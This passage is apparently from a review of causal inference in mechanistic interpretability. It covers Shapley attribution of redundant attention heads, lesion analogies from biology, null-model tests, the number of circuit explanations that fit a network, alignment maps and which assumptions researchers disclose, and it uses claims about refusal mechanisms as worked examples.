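where v is the outcome with those heads working. It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either head suffices and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when the behaviour needs both. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that such interactions can arise among every subset of patched components, so scores from single patches need not predict the result of patching them together.

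Shapley values give a primary head and a perfect backup one half each, even if only the primary head was active in the normal run. They measure what each head can contribute across many ablated versions of the network, whereas actual causation concerns what happened in one run. Each head's value also shrinks as the number of interchangeable heads grows. Ten such heads get 0.1 each, so a researcher who kept only heads above 0.2 would discard them all.

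Calculating Shapley values exactly for n components requires testing all 2^n subsets, so researchers sample random orders instead. In the OR gate, a head's credit in each order is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so 100 orders give a standard error of 0.05. In GPT-2 Small, each order takes 145 forward passes per prompt, or 14,500 for all 100. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) saves computation by removing heads in random order and stopping once fewer than half remain. Stopping early makes redundant heads look less important, because their effects appear only after their substitutes have been removed. In a model with many heads, each of two interchangeable heads would get about 0.25 instead of 0.5, and each of ten would get about 0.0002 instead of 0.1.

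### Lesions in finches and mice

Biologists also have to account for changes in the brain after an injury. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts singing at once, but birds with a permanent lesion recover their song. If singing depended on a function that only this region could perform, the permanent lesion should have done at least as much harm as temporary silencing. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so its immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution.

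An ablation in a network with fixed parameters resembles the temporary silencing, because the later layers cannot learn new responses. Removing the component and continuing training would be the nearest equivalent of the permanent lesion. If the behaviour returned, this would show that the network could learn to produce it without the component, but not that it was already doing so before the removal.

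An experiment on mice tested for redundancy by silencing the motor cortex on one side of the brain or both. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in the motor cortex on each side predicts what it will do. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly returned to normal afterwards. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Hu and colleagues conclude that the sides are partly redundant and that an intact side can restore the other. Someone who silenced one side and recorded activity only at the end of the waiting period could have missed the disturbance.

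## Whether an intervention singles out one explanation

An intervention may have a large effect, measured precisely and without confounding, and still leave many explanations possible. For example, when either of two attention heads can produce a behaviour, a circuit containing only one of them reproduces it, whichever head is included. Both test results are correct, but the two circuits are rival accounts of how the network works. Statisticians say that evidence identifies a quantity if, under stated assumptions, it leaves only one possible value. Researchers can hold explanations to the same standard.

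### Three levels of claim about refusals

Pearl's three levels of causal question are association, intervention and counterfactual. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use these levels to sort claims about why a model refuses requests. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

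| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A classifier predicts refusals from one layer's activations | Refusals are predictable from this layer | This layer computes the refusal |
| Intervention | Replacing the layer's activations changes the refusal rate | Changing this layer changes refusals under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
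| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, a certain change to the activations would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked on this run | The change would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues think most counterfactual claims about networks are really intervention results. Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps: infer the background conditions of the actual case, make the change, and work out what follows with those conditions held fixed. They argue that activation patching carries out only the second step.

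This objection seems too strict for claims about activations. A frozen network's only background conditions are the prompt and any random draws, so a researcher who has both can rerun the prompt with one activation changed and see exactly what would have happened. An epidemiologist can't do this because most of a patient's background conditions can't be observed. The objection is much stronger for claims about concepts. Evaluating the claim "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" requires an equation that turns recognition into activations, and nobody has one.

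The same gap appears in steering, where a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If the refusal rate rises steadily as the researcher adds more of the vector, the vector can be used to control refusal. This doesn't show that the model has a "refusal variable", because the vector may mix refusal with other concepts or work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues would want to see the vector work on other kinds of prompt and have little effect on unrelated behaviour.

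### Whether a finding transfers to new inputs

Elias Bareinboim and Pearl developed the theory of transportability, which deals with when an effect found in one setting will hold in another. If the mix of inputs changes, such as the proportions of senior and junior CVs, but the effect on each type of input stays the same, a researcher can reweight the effects already measured.

If a researcher never tested a kind of jailbreak, they have no measured effect to reweight and must base any prediction on an explanation. Explanations that fit the tests equally well may lead to different predictions. Suppose ablating a component lowers the refusal rate, and every harmful request in the tests contains a word such as "poison". The component might detect harmful intent, or it might detect the words themselves. Either would explain the fall in refusals, but they lead to different predictions about a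 harmful request that avoids such words and about a harmless question about rat poison. Testing a few prompts of these two kinds could show which explanation is right, whereas even a thousand more of the original kind would only narrow the confidence interval.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the evidence cannot separate, and they stress that its size depends on which tests are available. Their analogy is a pair of iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that can be told apart with a magnet but not by sight or weight.

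They use this idea to account for several known failures, including edits to a model's factual knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. The idea explains why such failures can happen, but to show that it predicts them, researchers would have to say in advance which edits will survive a paraphrase.

### Explanations of random networks

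In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis linked parts of the salmon's brain to the emotions in the photographs because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from neural networks. For example, maps that highlight the important parts of an image can still look sensible after researchers randomise the network's weights, and sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights.

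The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the explanation depends on the random seed or the sample of data, or the analyst has not corrected for multiple tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the study measures one thing and the claim is about another, as when someone cites a probe's accuracy as evidence that a network uses a concept.

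Standard statistical practice deals with estimation error. For much of the mismatch problem, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a null model, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B null models, then calculates

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If a probe scores 80% on a trained network, and 3 of 100 random networks reach 80%, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks can be enough to get p below 0.05, since p is 1/21 ≈ 0.048 if none of them matches the trained network.

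The test greatly weakened some familiar findings. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but no layer's accuracy was significantly higher than in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network's activations still preserve a lot of information about the review's words, so a probe can learn that "terrible" goes with negative reviews. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers outperformed the random copies.

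The choice of null model determines what the comparison shows. In a test of whether a small Pythia model represents geography, the null models kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, and the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. The later layers added something, but much of the geographical information was already in the embeddings. If researchers had compared the model only with random guessing, they would have credited all of that information to the layer under study.

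Beating a null model shows that training gave the network something that random weights lack, but not which explanation of that difference is correct.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "a without b" and "b without a".

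Researchers often look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the interpretations of each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

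The alternative is to propose an algorithm first and then use interchange interventions to find where the network carries it out. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers increased from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

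These totals overstate how much the explanations differ. Two circuits count as different if one has a single extra neuron, and two readings count as different if they differ on a single gate. But even one pair of different algorithms with perfect scores shows that a perfect score doesn't establish which algorithm a network uses.

It is unclear how the number of explanations changes in large models. Training the small network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. A large language model performs far more tasks but also has far more neurons, and these differences may push the count in opposite directions. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at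 scale should show why. That is fair, but their experiments can't show how many seriously different explanations of a large model would survive.

### Alignments that can fit anything

The XOR search matched each variable to a group of neurons. Other methods use a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, and match a variable in the proposed algorithm to some of those coordinates. To test the match, a researcher converts the activations from two inputs, swaps the chosen coordinates and converts back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps.

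Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect alignment then exists between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can form a list, as all finite strings of text can.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
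4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

A network that has memorised the sums of three numbers, x, y and z, shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose the proposed algorithm calculates x + y first. Each input produces its own activations, so φ can identify the input from them, calculate x + y and place the result in the new coordinates. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return activations that make the network output the answer the algorithm predicts. The interchange accuracy is 100%, even though φ calculates x + y and the network does not.

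The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the Mary and John task. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. The maps reached perfect interchange accuracy in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because the networks violate its fifth assumption.

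Testing the map on names not used to train it did expose the problem, because interchange accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable for their order. Researchers can run this check on any alignment, and it is more informative than testing on new sentences that reuse the same names.

Linear maps gave more sensible results, with accuracy that roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's own performance as it trained. But restricting φ to linear maps assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but noted that small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues also tested a small network that compared pairs of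 inputs. With linear maps, the relevant variables seemed hard to find in its third layer, while flexible maps found them almost perfectly in every layer. The apparent location of a variable can therefore depend on which maps the researcher allows.

Restricting the map to be linear does not fully prevent false findings either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can link unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map, but the more flexible linear maps increased the risk of such false findings. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even when a network and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention, their agreement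 may not show where the network represents each variable.

### Choosing the variables

All of these tests assume that the researcher has already chosen the variables. The consistency assumption requires a well-defined treatment, but the definition can't come from the mathematics. In his 2016 article *Does Water Kill?*, the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán pointed out that the question "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change.

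Claims about a model's truthfulness have the same problem. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions before and after a researcher ablates an attention head.

| | Correct answers | Declines to answer | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| After ablation | 60 | 35 | 5 |

The ablation lowered the rate of correct answers from 70% to 60% but raised the rate at which the model avoided false statements from 80% to 95%. The experiment is equally sound whichever rate is used to define truthfulness, but the claim "this head makes the model truthful" is true only if truthfulness means giving correct answers rather than avoiding false statements.

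Methods that discover features automatically still involve this choice. A sparse autoencoder's features depend on its training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features. Many sets of features can meet this objective about equally well. Someone also has to name the features. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the honest examples in a dataset are also the more formal ones, no one can tell from the data whether a feature represents honesty or formality.

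The statistician David Freedman argued in 1991 that careful fieldwork often matters more than sophisticated models. His example was John Snow's 1854 investigation of cholera, in which Snow went door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water. Researchers studying language models could do the equivalent by defining each variable in plain words, having a person or a model label outputs by that definition, and checking a sample by hand. Publishing the labelling procedure with the code would let other researchers challenge the definition.

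Under this argument, the effect of an ablation is still a matter of fact once a researcher has defined what to measure. Some claims need little interpretation, such as the claim that zeroing a head lowers the log-probability of a particular word by 0.4. The problem arises when the researcher describes the result with a word like "truthfulness" instead of stating what was measured.

### What researchers disclose

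In other fields, authors often state the assumptions that support a causal claim so that readers can challenge them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for such statements in ten papers from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks. The papers covered circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions elsewhere, and four stated none explicitly.

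Lin and Liu summarise their objection as "validation is not identification". A test can show that an intervention works without checking the assumption that links the result to the explanation:

| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Patching changes the output | The effect does not come from a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | Activating a feature changes behaviour | The features are the model's own basic units |
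| Causal abstraction | High interchange accuracy | The search found a real alignment and not an artefact |
| Probing followed by ablation | Ablation changes behaviour | The concept is in one place, and the ablation removes all of it |

Five of the ten papers offered such evidence as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two were mainly about the flaws of existing methods. The omission matters because other researchers later trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one, which makes it hard to see how either set could be the model's basic units.

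The ten papers were not a random sample, and only one person coded them, so the audit cannot show how common the omission is. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. This is weak evidence about the papers themselves, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether such a section existed. The coders agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

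Joshi and colleagues found a related problem in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. In about 54%, the wording suggested a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy than the method could support, for example by calling a set of components "the circuit" after a patching experiment. Treating some conventional phrases as harmless reduced the figure to 47%. A language model did the initial coding, and seven models agreed only moderately on the level of each claim. The coding also treated "may encode" like "encodes". Joshi and colleagues present the result as a measure of how readers could misunderstand the claims, not of whether the experiments were sound.

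Lin and Liu want conferences to ask authors for five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the effect or mechanism.
3. List the assumptions, with reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change without it, or say what evidence would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

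For the GPT-2 circuit that completes the Mary and John sentences, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that patching doesn't activate others. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill in such a list mechanically. Listing an assumption would still give reviewers a specific statement to test, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

### Narrowing the field or accepting several explanations

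Researchers can narrow down competing explanations by restricting which ones are allowed, for instance by preferring the simplest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows the limits of this with an OR gate whose inputs, nodes A and B, both copy a value X that is 0 or 1. Any node left out of a proposed circuit is set to 0, so on ordinary inputs the circuits with only A, only B and both nodes all match the network. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the only one that includes both pathways and leaves a tie between the other two, which no rule that treats A and B alike can break.

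Another response is to test more interventions on the network. If a researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes remains. If at least one candidate predicts every result correctly, adding interventions cannot increase the number of perfect explanations. The researcher in this example already knew which interventions would separate the candidates, but finding them in a large network is much harder.

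Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) automate the search for interventions that distinguish between explanations in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Their method starts with a set of candidate explanations and looks for an intervention whose effect they predict differently. It runs that intervention on the real system, discards the candidates that predicted wrongly and repeats. It stops when the remaining candidates agree on the effect of every permitted intervention below a chosen cost. Several may remain, but if the correct explanation was among the original candidates, they all predict the effects of those interventions correctly.

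The researchers tried the method on networks that read three-digit images in which the ink colour varied with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors in ordinary testing on held-out images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with the label based on its shape 26% of the time. The method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify what each network was responding to.

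The guarantee fails if the correct explanation isn't on the original list. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, and the method could then issue invalid certificates for interventions on that unit without warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid certificates. A researcher using this method should therefore save some interventions for checking the final result.

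The pragmatic response is to accept several explanations if they let us predict and control the network well enough. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but give the same predictions. They also note that Wu and colleagues defended alignment search partly on pragmatic grounds in the dispute over patching single directions. Joshi and colleagues object that success on one set of tests is useful only if it carries over to the situations that matter, which again raises the question of which explanations the tests ruled out.

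*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view but asks researchers to state which questions an explanation is supposed to answer. They can then score an explanation e by its average error,

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where q is a question drawn from the stated set and D measures the difference between the answers. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them.

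Suppose that in the network with two copying nodes, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose also that 90% of the questions are about ordinary inputs and 10% are about what happens when B is set to 1. The circuit with only A is wrong on half of the questions about setting B, so its average error is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. That may be good enough for predicting the network's normal output. But an engineer who relies on this circuit and deletes A to switch the behaviour off will find that nothing changes, because B still copies the input.
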